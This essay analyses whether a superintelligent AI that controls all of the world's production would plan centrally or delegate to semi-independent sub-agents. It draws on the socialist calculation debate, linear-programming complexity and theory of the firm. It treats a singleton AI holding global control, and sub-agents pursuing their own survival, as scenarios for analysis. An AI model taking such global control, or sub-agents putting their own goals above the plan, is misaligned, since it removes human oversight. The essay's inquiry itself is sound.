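# Would a single superintelligent planner need to decentralize into semi-independent agents?

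## The question, and the debate about planning it comes from

An economic planner is a single decision-maker, either a human office or a machine, that decides how every resource in its domain is used. Twentieth-century economists disagreed about whether any planner could run a modern economy well. Their dispute bears on the newer question of whether a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any person at every kind of reasoning, could direct a whole world from one center or would have to leave much of the decision-making to semi-independent parts of itself.

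Suppose an AI controls all the mines, factories and machines on Earth, and must decide every hour what each one does. Then a tin mine floods. Solder factories on three continents use tin, some of them can switch to other metals, and those metals have other uses. The AI could gather every relevant fact in one place, work out a new plan for the planet and send out orders. Or it could let the controllers at the mine and the solder factories respond on their own, with a little information from the center about how scarce tin has become. Is the first approach possible, and if so, would it work better than the second?

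The economists who first fought over this had human offices in mind, and some of their arguments depend on that while others do not.

### The calculation debate

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises opened the socialist calculation debate, over whether an economy without markets in capital goods can allocate resources rationally. Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, considered a society in which the community owns all the means of production. People there can still trade consumer goods, and the authorities have to take account of the rates at which they trade, such as five cigarettes for one cigar. But nobody buys or sells machines, raw materials or half-finished products, so these have no prices. Mises argued that without those prices, the authorities cannot tell whether one way of making a thing costs more than another.

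Mises gave the example of a railroad, which would make some transport cheaper but use up iron, coal, labor and machinery. Nobody can subtract tons of iron from hours of labor, so comparing the railroad's benefits with the resources it uses requires a common unit, and Mises thought only money prices could supply one. Without prices, the authorities could still order the railroad built, but their decision would rest on "vague estimates".

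Mises limited this claim in ways that matter for an AI. Robinson Crusoe and the head of a self-sufficient household can more or less manage without prices, because one person can review the whole process of production. In theory, an economy in which the same events recur forever could manage too. Mises thought the mind of one man was "too weak" for the job in a developed economy, but he was describing human minds. He also allowed that the authorities might value a resource by working out which needs would go unmet if they withdrew it. That is close to what later economists call a shadow price, the gain in a plan's value from one more unit of a scarce resource. He denied only that the authorities could convert such values into a common money price. It is hard to see why that conversion would matter much to a planner able to do the sums.

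In *Socialism*, the book in which he expanded the essay, Mises added the condition that the planned community "embraces the whole world". This fits the AI case better than it fitted any real state. Mises observed that the Bolsheviks could base their decisions on prices formed in markets abroad. A planner in control of the Earth would have no foreign markets to take prices from. It would have only the last prices from before it took over, and these would become outdated.

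Two Italian economists, Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone, had already described the very large system of simultaneous equations that a socialist planner would have to solve to find a consistent set of prices. Barone thought the task hopeless in practice, as did Friedrich Hayek, a fellow Austrian who sided with Mises. Denis (2014) points out in *Economic calculation* that Hayek conceded in 1935 that the mathematical solution involved no logical contradiction, but ruled it out as "humanly impracticable". That argument does not automatically apply to a planner that is not human.

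The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered that nobody had to solve the equations on paper. *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (Lange, 1936) describes a Central Planning Board that announces a price for every capital good. The managers of public enterprises take these prices as fixed, choose the cheapest method of production, and produce up to the point where one more unit would cost as much as it sells for. The board then raises the price of any good for which demand exceeds supply, lowers it where supply exceeds demand, and lets the managers decide again. Lange argued that repeating these corrections often enough would lead to the prices that the equations would have given. The first prices could be random, though in practice the board would start from the prices it inherited. Lange credited Mises with having forced socialists to face the problem.

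This scheme has a single owner but many decision-makers, and Hayek attacked it on that point. Jacek Kochanowicz, who introduced a 1990 edition of Mises's essay, summarizes the objection by saying that the board would need an army of controllers to verify the managers' figures, and that it was unclear what would keep the managers from cheating. Henderson, in a short biography of Lange, records a simpler complaint, that a board mimicking competition seems inferior to real competition. According to Denis, however, economists widely regarded the socialists as the winners by 1948, and it took several later waves of Austrian writers, helped by the collapse of the Soviet Union, to reopen the debate.

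By 1945 Hayek had changed his argument. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) granted that the problem of finding the best use of resources is "purely one of logic" for anyone who has all the data, but argued that the data are scattered among many people and no one mind can ever receive them all. Economists call this the knowledge problem. Much of what matters is knowledge of particular circumstances, such as a machine standing half idle, a surplus stock that could bridge an interruption, or a tramp steamer about to sail with an empty hold. Statistics cannot convey this knowledge to a central office, because a statistician has to lump together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may be decisive for a given decision. The planner must therefore find a way to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

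The man on the spot still needs to fit his decisions to everyone else's, and Hayek thought prices let him do so with very little information. In his example, which was also about tin, the price rises because a source of supply fails or someone finds a new use for the metal. Users of tin economize without knowing which has happened, makers of substitutes see their own prices move, and the effects spread until the whole economy has adjusted to an event that only a handful of people know about.

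Hayek conceded that it was "just conceptually possible" for one mind with all the information to reach the result that the market reaches. He also conceded that even that mind would not rework the entire plan after every small change. It would give each scarce resource a number for its importance to the whole, and adjust by those numbers. So on Hayek's own view, a perfect planner would use something like prices to save work, even with no owners or rivals.

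In 1940 Lange promised Hayek a reply to an earlier article, but he did not write it. Kowalik (1987), in *Oskar Lange's Lectures on the Economic Operation of a Socialist Society*, thinks the most likely reason is that Lange's views were moving toward a mixed economy with a full market. The reply came a quarter of a century later in "The Computer and the Market", published in 1967 after Lange's death. Lange wrote that if he were rewriting his old article, he would tell his critics to put the equations on an electronic computer, which would solve them in less than a second. He now described the market as a pre-electronic computing device that works slowly, overshoots and may never settle, and he said that each correction makes somebody poorer. But he also wrote that some economies might be too complex for any computer, and that the planner would then have to fall back on the market, which has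 the greater capacity. Yuri Maltsev, in a foreword to Mises's essay, recalls a more pessimistic quip by the Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko that a fully balanced plan for the coming year would be ready, with the help of computers, in 30,000 years.

Lange's reply answers the argument about equations, but it is much less effective against Hayek's argument of 1945. A computer can only solve equations whose coefficients somebody has entered, and Hayek's complaint was that nobody holds the coefficients. According to the blog Conversable Economist, the economists Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela made this point in 2023 against people who now hold Lange's view. Their chief example was Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, who expects big data and artificial intelligence to make a planned economy workable within three decades. They answer that Ma, like Lange, mistakes a problem of knowledge for one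 of computation. That seems right as a criticism of Lange, but it is weaker against an AI with sensors on every machine it owns, because such an AI has access to at least some of the scattered facts. It may still be unable to bring them together in time to use them.

### One decision-maker at the top

The AI in the tin example is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines the term as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent threats to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively control the major features of its domain. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine could be a singleton. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach. Bostrom also counts a moral code that everyone follows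 and enforces, provided it coordinates behavior tightly enough, so a singleton doesn't need a central office.

The definition specifies who can overrule whom, but not how the work gets done. Bostrom writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic". It could contain many kinds of independent agents with disparate goals, as a liberal democracy does. A superintelligent machine might limit itself to enforcing a few background conditions such as security, and might deliberately increase the diversity within its domain if that helped it reach its goals. Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would share the rigidity and micromanagement of large human bureaucracies. He describes these arrangements as possible but does not argue that efficiency would push a singleton toward any of them, which is the question here.

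A singleton contrasts with a multipolar outcome, a future in which several powers coexist and none can overrule the rest. Bostrom similarly describes a multipolar world in which "opposing agencies have significant powers". He also thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, but that is a separate claim. A singleton with a million semi-independent parts is still a singleton as long as its top level can overrule every one of them. Therefore, even if a planner must decentralize, it doesn't follow that the outcome must be multipolar.

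### Four things "decentralize" can mean

People use the word for at least four different arrangements, which the flooded mine helps to separate.

1. Computation spread over many places. The planning program runs on ten thousand computers in as many cities, but the plan is the one that a single big computer would have produced, and the mine waits for it.
2. Local discretion. The controller at the mine starts the spare pumps and cuts shipments on its own information, without asking the center first.
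3. Assigned objectives or budgets. The center gives the mine a power allowance and a price list, with the instruction to maximize the value of its output. The mine's controller works to that narrower target, which the center chose and can change.
4. Final goals of their own. The mine's controller pursues something for its own sake that the planner never assigned, its own survival perhaps, and follows the plan only as far as the plan serves that end.

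The question becomes substantive when local parts of the system can make some decisions themselves. Spreading out the computation alone raises no difficulty in principle, and neither side in the calculation debate would have objected to it.

Lange's managers had local discretion and an assigned objective. Hayek's man on the spot had discretion too, but as a private person he also had purposes of his own. Most of the confusion about AI planners comes from failing to separate local discretion from final goals. Hayek's argument, if it is sound, shows that somebody near the mine must decide. In a human economy that person always has private ends, so a case for local discretion looks like a case for independent agents as well. A machine, however, may have local discretion without having final goals of its own. Missing this distinction, one reader of Hayek concludes that a singleton would have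 to dissolve into rivals, while another notices that copies of one program can share a goal and concludes that the program has no need to decentralize at all.

Mises considered a socialist economy in which a coal syndicate supplies an iron syndicate against payment, under a common supreme authority. He denied that a genuine price could form unless each syndicate owned its means of production. Denis disagrees. He argues that calculation requires "several control", meaning that different people control different resources, and that public ownership is compatible with this. He reports searching Mises's essay and book for an argument that private ownership is essential, and finding only assertion. That is a little hard on Mises, who argues in *Socialism* that the pursuit of profit drives the whole process by which prices form, and that managers told to behave as if they were entrepreneurs would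 lack that motive. But this argument depends on human motivation. If a planner can build parts that minimize cost without any prospect of reward, Mises's argument that trade between the parts requires independent owners fails.

### Planning for oneself and planning for others

Besides the size of the task, a human planning office faced two problems because it served millions of people with aims of their own. It had to find out what those people wanted, though Hayek wrote that "only these individuals know" the relative importance of their ends. It also relied on people who had reasons to misreport and to hold back effort. For example, a manager could get an easier target by understating what his plant could make. Mises complained that socialists avoided this problem by assuming that private and general interests could never conflict under socialism.

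An AI that pursues its own goal with its own machines has neither problem, at least at the start. Nobody else has to tell it what it wants, and a water gauge has no motive to misreport. It partly resembles Mises's Crusoe, or the head of his self-sufficient household. Mises exempted them because a single will decided everything and production was simple enough for one person to survey. The AI meets the first condition, but its economy would be at least as complex as today's, so it meets the second only if its ability to survey production keeps pace. Part of Hayek's problem also remains, because the water level in the mine still has to be measured at the mine.

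An AI that serves human wishes, by contrast, inherits both of the planning office's problems. It is hard to decide what eight billion people prefer, though Mises thought a community could easily decide whether it preferred 1,000 hectolitres of wine to 500 of oil, since that was simply a matter of will. People will also overstate their needs once they learn that doing so brings larger rations. A market in consumer goods would help, and both Mises and Lange assumed that a socialist society would keep one. The AI could infer people's wishes from what they choose to pay for, while a single plan covered everything up to the point of sale. It would still miss the value of anything that nobody buys or sells. Mises's example was the beauty of a waterfall that a new waterworks would spoil.

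Even if every machine this kind of AI owns follows a single plan, the people it serves are also agents in its domain from the start, and they have their own final goals.

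## The view that enough computing power lets one planner run everything

Lange's last reply to Hayek left others to defend the thesis that if a market is a device for solving equations, a faster device can replace it. The computer scientist Paul Cockshott developed this thesis in his 1990 paper *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, which treats every computation as a physical process that uses resources and takes time, whether clerks or electronic circuits perform it. On this view, as on Lange's, a market is a slow computer. It corrects a price only after somebody has produced too much or too little, so a single step can take months or years, and by then the resources and demands have changed. A planner that makes the same corrections inside a machine can run through thousands of them before moving any materials.

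Cockshott also accepted that an answer is worthless if it arrives too late for anyone to act on it, so he judged the thesis by whether a national plan could be ready within a few months at most, and preferably on the same day.

That leaves Hayek's objection that nobody has the data to put into the computer. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) accepts that Hayek was right about the past but argues that AI undermines his premises, because it turns what local people know into data that can be transferred and increases how much information one center can process and act on. Combined with Cockshott's argument, this makes a strong position. Its supporters can accept that knowledge was scattered and that planning offices were overwhelmed, but attribute both problems to the limits of human planners and informants.

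### A plan and its prices

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich showed how to state the planner's task as a linear program. The planner gives each product a value, then picks the quantities that maximize total value without using more of any resource than is available. "Linear" means that resource use and value grow in proportion to the quantity produced, so the thousandth tractor takes as much steel as the first.

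Suppose a planner makes only tractors, worth 3 each, and trucks, worth 2 each. A tractor takes two units of steel and one of labor, while a truck takes one unit of each. The planner has 100 units of steel and 80 of labor. With x tractors and y trucks, the problem is:

- maximize 3x + 2y
- subject to 2x + y ≤ 100 (steel)
- and x + y ≤ 80 (labor).

If the planner made only tractors, it would run out of steel after 50, worth 150 in total. If it made only trucks, it would run out of labor after 80, worth 160 in total, with 20 units of steel left over. The best plan is to make 20 tractors and 60 trucks, which uses all the steel and labor and is worth 180.

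One more unit of steel would allow 21 tractors and 59 trucks, and one more unit of labor would allow 19 tractors and 62 trucks. Either output is worth 181, so steel and labor each have a shadow price of 1. These prices prove that no better plan exists. At 1 per unit, all the steel and labor together are worth 180, and neither a tractor nor a truck is worth more than the inputs used to make it, so no combination of them can be worth more than 180.

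The planner gets these prices from the same calculation that yields the plan, without anyone buying or selling. They express steel and labor in a common unit, which Mises thought only money could do. They also let a workshop make some decisions without asking the center. If an engineer finds a way to build a truck from half a unit of steel and 1.6 units of labor, the workshop can reject the idea because the inputs are worth 2.1 and the truck only 2.

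However, prices alone are not enough to run the workshops. A tractor costs 3 to make and is worth 3, and a truck costs 2 and is worth 2, so each workshop breaks even at every level of output. A tractor workshop with orders to maximize its profit has no reason to prefer making 20 tractors to making none, or 50. No workshop could gain by departing from the best plan, but it can't work out from the prices how much the plan requires it to make. (It could if each extra tractor cost a little more to make than the one before.) So the center has to send quantities as well, or do what Lange's board did and wait for shortages and surpluses to show which workshops have made too little or too much.

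### How the work grows with the number of goods

A real economy has millions of products, and a table with a row and a column for each would be enormous. Cockshott pointed out that nearly all of it would be empty, because a typical product has perhaps only hundreds of direct inputs. He instead stored a list of inputs for each product and replaced the linear program with a simpler procedure.

The planner first sets a target output for every product. Cockshott's program then divides the existing stocks among the industries at random, finds the input that limits each industry's output, and puts whatever the industry cannot use into a reserve. It gives the reserve to the industries furthest below target, shifts resources from the most successful industries to the least successful, and repeats this until further rounds bring little improvement. For N products, the work grows roughly as N log N,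 only slightly faster than N. Cockshott estimated 10 to 100 billion steps for a million products, which would have taken the fastest computers of the time between a few seconds and about half a minute. In trial runs on made-up economies, the procedure left some stocks idle, so he added random disturbances to move it toward better solutions.

Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell later proposed planning a whole economy in physical units by similar means. In *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning*, Samothrakis (2020) proposes redoing the plan every night, after each factory reports how its needs change with its output and each citizen reports what they expect to want. In simulations, planning 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods was trivial on ordinary hardware. Samothrakis writes that even opponents of planning now accept that computation should not be an issue.

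The statistician Cosma Shalizi, a critic of unregulated markets, did not accept this view. Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, estimated how many steps it would take to solve Kantorovich's full problem. The upper bound he used for a linear program with n variables grows roughly as n to the power 3.5, so a thousandfold increase in the number of goods raises the bound by a factor of about 3 × 10^10.

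The economist Alec Nove counted 12 million distinct products in the Soviet economy of 1983, down to particular ball bearings and sizes of brown shoe. In 2012, good commercial software could handle 12 million variables on a desktop computer in a few minutes, which Shalizi generously rounded down to one second. But a plan needs more variables than there are products, because a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow. The plan must count the same coat in two cities as two goods, or it will leave out transport. With only a thousand locations there are 12 billion variables, and because solving time grows faster than the number of variables, the one second becomes a thousand years. Goods that spoil, or that people need on a particular date, multiply the number of variables again.

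Shalizi also ruled out the obvious shortcuts. Accepting a rougher plan saves little computation, because the number of steps depends only on the logarithm of the permitted error. Computing just the shadow prices saves nothing, since as far as anyone knew they were as hard to find as the plan. Dividing the economy into separate problems would save a great deal if the pieces were independent, but at the very least they all compete for the same labor.

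A planner could let each of its computers optimize one piece as if it were independent of the rest. Each computer would then be "something very much like a firm", and the mismatches between them would resemble the anarchy of the market. This is the essay's most interesting step for the question of decentralization, because Shalizi derives semi-independent parts from the amount of computation required, without assuming hidden knowledge or selfish managers. But nothing in this step implies that the parts would have different goals, and he notes that the state could own all of them.

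When readers cited Cockshott against him, Shalizi answered in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012) that Cockshott had only shown how to add up what a plan needs once somebody has decided what to make and how to make it. That is slightly unfair, since Cockshott's procedure also rations scarce stocks. But it takes the targets as given and allows only one recipe per product, whereas a linear program is meant to choose both.

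In the tractor example, a planner who fixed the target at equal numbers of tractors and trucks would get about 33 of each, worth 167 instead of 180. Nor can anybody tell whether a production method is efficient without knowing what is scarce, which depends on the rest of the plan. The steel-saving truck was a waste when there were 100 units of steel. If the supply fell to 60, steel would have a shadow price of 2 and labor, now in surplus, a price of zero. The same truck would then cost 1 and be worth 2.

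Shalizi wins the argument with Cockshott, but his estimate of a thousand years depends on the computer and the algorithm he assumed. He says the difficulty is one of scale, not principle. A computer 30 billion times faster would overcome it, and at the old pace of Moore's law, when computing speed doubled about every year and a half, reaching that speed would take roughly half a century. Computing power for the largest AI training runs has grown faster, multiplying by four to five each year since 2010, according to figures cited by Brynjolfsson and Hitzig. At that rate, a factor of 30 billion takes 15 to 17 years. But much of that growth came from spending on more hardware, and Shalizi warns that spreading a linear program over many processors speeds it up only when the problem has a convenient structure, which an economy may well lack.

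Some algorithms also have better guarantees than the one Shalizi used. Cohen, Lee and Song (2018), in *Solving Linear Programs in the Current Matrix Multiplication Time*, presented a method with an exponent of about 2.37, the same as the exponent then known for multiplying two large matrices. A thousandfold more goods then takes about 13 million times as many steps, and Shalizi's thousand years shrink to five months. This compares growth rates only, and the method could be much slower than commercial software on problems of ordinary size. The catalog *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a further reduction of the matrix exponent, to at most 9/4, by an OpenAI model. This helps the planner only slightly, because another term in Cohen and colleagues' formula, with an exponent of about 2.34, then becomes the largest. Shalizi doubted that any method could do better than taking a thousand times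 as long for a thousand times the goods. At that rate, his one second would become 17 minutes, which is well within Cockshott's standard.

A planner could also use the market's own method without having a market. Shalizi cites work by Rob Axtell in which traders who bargain in pairs come close to a consistent set of prices in a number of steps that grows only as n squared. That was much faster than any centralized scheme Shalizi knew of, although the result depends on who happens to trade with whom. But a computer can simulate this bargaining, so if it is the fastest procedure available, a planner can run it internally and issue the result as an order.

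### The linear programming result of November 2026

On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-discovered algorithm that settled one of the main open questions about linear programming. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that mathematicians already had methods that run in weakly polynomial time. The number of steps in such a method stays below a fixed power of the problem's size, which includes the number of digits in the data. If the planner writes its steel requirements to twenty digits instead of two, the method may need more steps, and each step involves longer numbers.

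The number of arithmetic operations in a strongly polynomial algorithm depends only on the number of variables and constraints. In October, *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (2026) still described the search for one as "an outstanding open question". The mathematician Gil Kalai reported the discovery of such an algorithm four days after its release, in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026).

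This means that a planner can find an exact best plan, and that the limit on the number of operations does not depend on how finely it measures its inputs. A plan that combines millions of tons of ore with micrograms of catalyst no longer needs extra operations because of that range. But the number of goods was always a bigger obstacle than precision. In the formula Shalizi used, cutting the error from one percent to one part in a billion multiplies the work by only 4.5, whereas a thousandfold increase in goods multiplies it by 30 billion. "Polynomial" also permits any fixed power, so an algorithm that took n^10 steps would qualify even though it would be useless for an economy. The theorem therefore does not overturn Shalizi's estimate, and it does not address where the data come from or who chooses the values.

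Huiberts considers the practical relevance of a second result OpenAI released the same day, a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, limited. The disproof might seem to count against planning because it implies that the textbook simplex method, a standard technique that moves from corner to corner of the set of possible plans, cannot always finish in polynomial time. But software does not follow the textbook form, and the smallest counterexample in the proof has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, far more than any economy has goods.

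Shalizi's estimate that computing a plan would take a thousand years assumes algorithms that people devised. A superintelligent planner could look for better ones, and AI systems have already found some better algorithms. Only a proof that no fast method exists would rule out finding one, and nobody has such a proof for planning with linear technology.

### Start-up costs and the choice of values

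Linear programs leave out start-up costs, which make planning much harder. Shalizi's example is a regular flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk, which takes fuel, a crew and time on the runway even if the plane is nearly empty. Steel mills and software also have start-up costs.

Suppose that opening the tractor line takes 30 units of labor before the first tractor appears. The planner now has to compare two plans. With the line closed, it makes 80 trucks, worth 160. With the line open, it has 50 units of labor left, and the best it can do is 50 tractors, worth 150, so it should keep the line closed. It cannot average the two plans, because 25 tractors and 40 trucks would take 95 units of labor, including the start-up, and it has only 80. Mathematicians call such a problem nonconvex, meaning that a mixture of two workable plans may not be workable. With 40 lines to open or close, there are about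 a trillion combinations, each with its own linear program.

No general method solves such problems efficiently. One reason to think none ever would was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve certain basic logic problems must grow exponentially with their size. Computer scientists used it to argue that many other problems are about as hard. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, from October 2026, announced that the hypothesis is false. Faster methods may therefore exist, but even time that grows more slowly than exponentially can be far too long for a problem the size of an economy.

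But nonconvexity is a poor argument for splitting up the planner. As Shalizi points out, the theorems showing that markets are efficient also fail under nonconvexity, and real markets with large fixed costs tend toward monopoly and depend on accidents of history. Independent firms have no better method for choosing among a trillion combinations. They try some, and a planner can do that too. The planner will probably miss the best plan, but it only has to do better than its parts would separately.

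Shalizi's other objection is that the planner has no good source for the values that the calculation starts from, such as the 3 for a tractor and the 2 for a truck. An economy with 12 billion goods needs 12 billion of these values. Kantorovich avoided them by fixing the proportions in which the planner wanted the goods, but then somebody has to choose the proportions. Citizens could vote on a summary of the plan, but the planning office would have to fill in the details, which would require further judgments about what matters. A dictator couldn't supply all the values either, because no human being has real preferences about every kind of towel in every town.

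An AI with a definite goal of its own avoids most of this difficulty, because it values goods such as tractors and towels only as means to that goal, and the planning calculation gives their worth as shadow prices. An AI that serves people still faces it. Shalizi argues that even if everyone agreed on a plan, many would dislike the outcome, because people guess badly about what they want and what getting it will involve. A plan therefore needs constant correction from the people who live under it, and he knew of no substitute for markets that would provide this equally well. Samothrakis replies that most people have similar priorities, such as food, shelter, electricity and health, and that demand for these changes slowly enough to forecast. That seems reasonable for bread, but much less so for a product that nobody has tried yet.

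If the planner has enough resources to fully satisfy its goal, Shalizi observes, nothing is scarce and every shadow price falls to zero. The planner then only has to make sure that each process gets enough inputs, and Cockshott's procedure would be adequate in this case.

### When the center should make the decisions

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use a standard economic theory of the firm to ask who should own the equipment, not how long a plan takes to compute. Their simplest case has a headquarters and two local managers, for example a franchise company and the people who run two of its cafes. Each party puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighborhood likes to eat. Afterward they divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the parties could have joined. A manager who owns her cafe could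 run it alone if negotiations failed, so ownership raises her share and gives her more reason to make the effort.

The comparison depends on two numbers. The coordination gain λ (at least 1) is the factor by which effort becomes more productive when headquarters directs both cafes together. Local autonomy α (between 0 and 1) is the fraction of the benefit of a manager's effort that she could get with her own cafe and no headquarters.

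Take as the unit the benefit of a manager's effort when she and headquarters work with one cafe. If headquarters owns both cafes, the part of her incentive that depends on ownership is λ/6. If the managers own them, it is 1/6 + α/2. The first is larger when

λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns everything, so this condition is sufficient for centralized ownership to be better, though not necessary. When α is 0.2, a coordination gain above 1.6 is enough.

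The economists then suppose that there are N local units and that headquarters can process only K of them in time to coordinate them. If the units are alike, centralized ownership is better whenever

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Suppose there are ten units and α is again 0.2. If headquarters can process five of them, coordination must make effort about 2.49 times as productive. If it can process all ten, 1.24 times is enough. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise K, since language models can already read hundreds of pages at once and look up more facts as needed. They admit that the formula makes a strong assumption, that coordination multiplies the benefit by the same λ regardless of which units headquarters combines or how many.

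Both conditions presuppose that headquarters can obtain the managers' local knowledge. If that knowledge cannot leave a manager's head, the conclusion reverses, and the managers should always own the cafes. A cafe is then worthless to headquarters without its manager, so owning it gives headquarters no additional reason to invest, while taking it away from the manager weakens her reason to invest. This theorem reaches Hayek's conclusion, but the economists think AI removes the assumption that such knowledge cannot be transferred. Software can turn paper archives into searchable records, learn skills from recordings of experts who could not put those skills into words, and find patterns that nobody knew.

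Their earliest examples predate modern AI. In the 1980s the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used a system at headquarters to tell each store when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder said the company had "removed the decision-making process from the store level". Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite, and central managers decided what each store would stock. These cases show that a center can take over many decisions that Hayek would have left to the "man on the spot". But both companies bought their supplies at market prices and sold to customers who could shop elsewhere. Like Mises's Bolsheviks, they could plan using outside prices, which a planner of the whole world would lack.

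The model also needs changes to fit a single AI. The α in the formula comes from human bargaining. It counts against centralization because a manager who could leave and take her cafe with her works harder to improve it. If an AI can build a local controller that does its best without owning anything, α drops out. With ten units, the required gain then falls from 2.49 to 2 when the center can process five of them, and from 1.24 to 1 when it can process all ten, which means any coordination gain is enough in the second case.

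The limit on K also has a different effect when the planner is an AI. In the model, a unit that headquarters owns but cannot process loses the benefit of its manager's work with headquarters. An AI could let the local controller run that unit instead. If the center coordinates five units and leaves five alone, the total is 5λ + 5, compared with 10 if it coordinates none, so keeping control of all ten is better whenever λ is greater than 1. The shortage of capacity then justifies only local discretion for five units, which the center can take back. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some decisions to stay local even in an economy run entirely by AI, because signals take time to travel and no contract can foresee everything. But if the parts share the planner's goal, the second reason justifies letting them act when the plan does not cover a situation, rather than giving them ownership.

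### A simulated contest

In June 2026, *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) offered a fairly direct test of the argument by running a planner and two kinds of market in the same artificial economies. Each economy had 150 sectors, linked by a table of which products go into which others. The planner received demand figures with an average error of about 3 percent, calculated how much every sector had to produce, and gave priority to essential goods. In the first market, 140 firms responded to prices over ten rounds. The second, a "meta-market", added stronger hedging against shortages and smoother price changes. A separate program scored the results on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality, poor quality and violations of rights.

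The planner's average loss was 0.10, against 0.27 for the meta-market and 0.31 for the ordinary market. It also outperformed both markets in each of a hundred additional economies, and five searches for conditions in which it would do worse found none.

Fernández Salguero warns convincingly against reading this as a victory for planning. The program assigned firms to sectors at random, which left 61 of the 150 sectors in a representative economy with no firm, and no new firm could enter them. The planner produced in every sector. Only the planner used the table of inputs, while the firms did not buy materials from one another and could not anticipate bottlenecks. The program set the planner's rights violations at zero whatever the planner did. The planner also had a rule that raised the supply of essential goods toward 94 percent of demand, and the scoring program counted shortages of those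 goods as a loss. In a simulated fuel crisis, the planner left 8 percent of essential demand unmet and the ordinary market left 78 percent unmet, but the market had no reserves or rationing.

The experiment supports the claim that the arithmetic is manageable, at least for proportional recipes and targets that somebody has already chosen. Ninety rounds of calculation on a network of 2,600 products took less than a hundredth of a second. The experiment offers almost no evidence on Hayek's objection, because the program gave the planner an average of the hidden local information in each region, which the planner used to correct its estimate of demand.

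## The view that a planner would lack knowledge that only competition produces

In 1945 Hayek objected that the facts a planner needs are scattered among many people. Economists of the Austrian school, who follow Mises and Hayek, now often make a stronger claim, that some of those facts do not exist anywhere until people compete. Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, argue that advances in computation cannot replace discovery through competition. Boettke, Candela and Truitt, in *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2024), add that the missing knowledge emerges only within the market process, so collecting it was never the difficulty. If they are right, a planner with a perfect computer and a sensor on every machine would still lack values for many of the coefficients in its plan.

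Dapprich and Greenwood reply in *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate* that technological advances have important implications for whether planning can work, and report that some people now see the debate as a stalemate. One reason may be that the Austrian case combines at least five arguments with different premises. Some hold only where there are human consumers, one holds only where several owners compete, and others hold in any world that the planner cannot fully predict. The arguments that require human consumers don't apply to an AI that pursues its own goal, because it has no customers to satisfy.

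### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but cannot fully state. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi developed the idea, and the economist Don Lavoie brought it into the calculation debate in 1985. For example, some excellent cyclists can describe only loosely how they stay upright. Polanyi thought that recognizing a problem, or its solution, was a similar skill. Someone doing a jigsaw puzzle can't describe the missing piece exactly but may recognize it on sight.

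Boettke and colleagues apply this to entrepreneurs, who see what to make, or how to make it more cheaply, without following a method they could write down. They conclude that a computer cannot use such knowledge because it is "by definition inarticulate". They also expect central planning to lose knowledge because fewer people would be looking for problems and solutions.

Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* (2026) gives the example of a bank manager who meets a business owner asking for more time to repay a loan. She senses that something is wrong from his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he has changed since their earlier meetings, but she could not list these cues.

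The weak step in this argument is the inference that a computer can't use knowledge that nobody can state. Polanyi wrote that "a thorough schooling in the theory of the motorcar" could not replace a driver's skill. He may well have been right, but engineers built self-driving cars by training software on examples of driving. The software learned the skill without anybody stating it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig have this kind of case in mind when they say that AI makes local knowledge transferable. An AI could also copy a trained controller to a thousand sites without training each copy separately, as a human master must do with apprentices.

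Cosmos Institute accepts the driving example but thinks the bank manager's skill is different in kind, because she interprets people while a car deals with objects in space. Before anyone can train a model on meetings like hers, someone also has to decide what to record, perhaps the transcript and the loan's outcome but not the handshake. The model's training then reflects that person's judgment about what matters, and the model may not detect when that judgment no longer fits.

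This is a good objection to training a model on old bank files, but a weaker one against an AI that holds the meetings itself, chooses its own sensors and learns from how the loans turn out. Cosmos Institute considers roughly this kind of system and replies that it would lack the personal stake in the result that makes the manager so attentive. That explains why a human manager pays attention, but gives little reason to think an AI would need a personal stake to do the same.

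Karadimas (2023), in *The Epistemic Impossibility of Economic Calculation*, notes that Hayek's argument leaves open the possibility of an omniscient mind or machine, and tries to rule it out. Karadimas argues that people in a local setting observe events directly, while a planner receives only representations of them, such as datasets, which omit some events and include others that fit no economic model.

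This argument assumes that the planner and the observer are different. If an AI's own controller runs the mine, the controller is the observer, and it can still use knowledge at the mine that it cannot pass on to the center. The argument then supports local discretion, but it gives no reason for the controller to own the mine. The claim that planning means fewer people looking for problems relies on the same assumption, since an AI with a million controllers has a million observers.

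An AI pursuing its own ends would have little use for the bank manager's skill, because nobody would ask it for a loan. It would still need to know, for example, how a particular furnace behaves before it fails, but a controller can learn that by running the furnace.

An AI that serves people also has to learn what they want. Martinelli, in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, counts people's sense of their own preferences as tacit knowledge, even for things they have no conscious preference about. But a person who can't describe the chair she wants can usually pick one out, so the AI needs to let people choose between real chairs, which doesn't require the chair factories to have competing owners.

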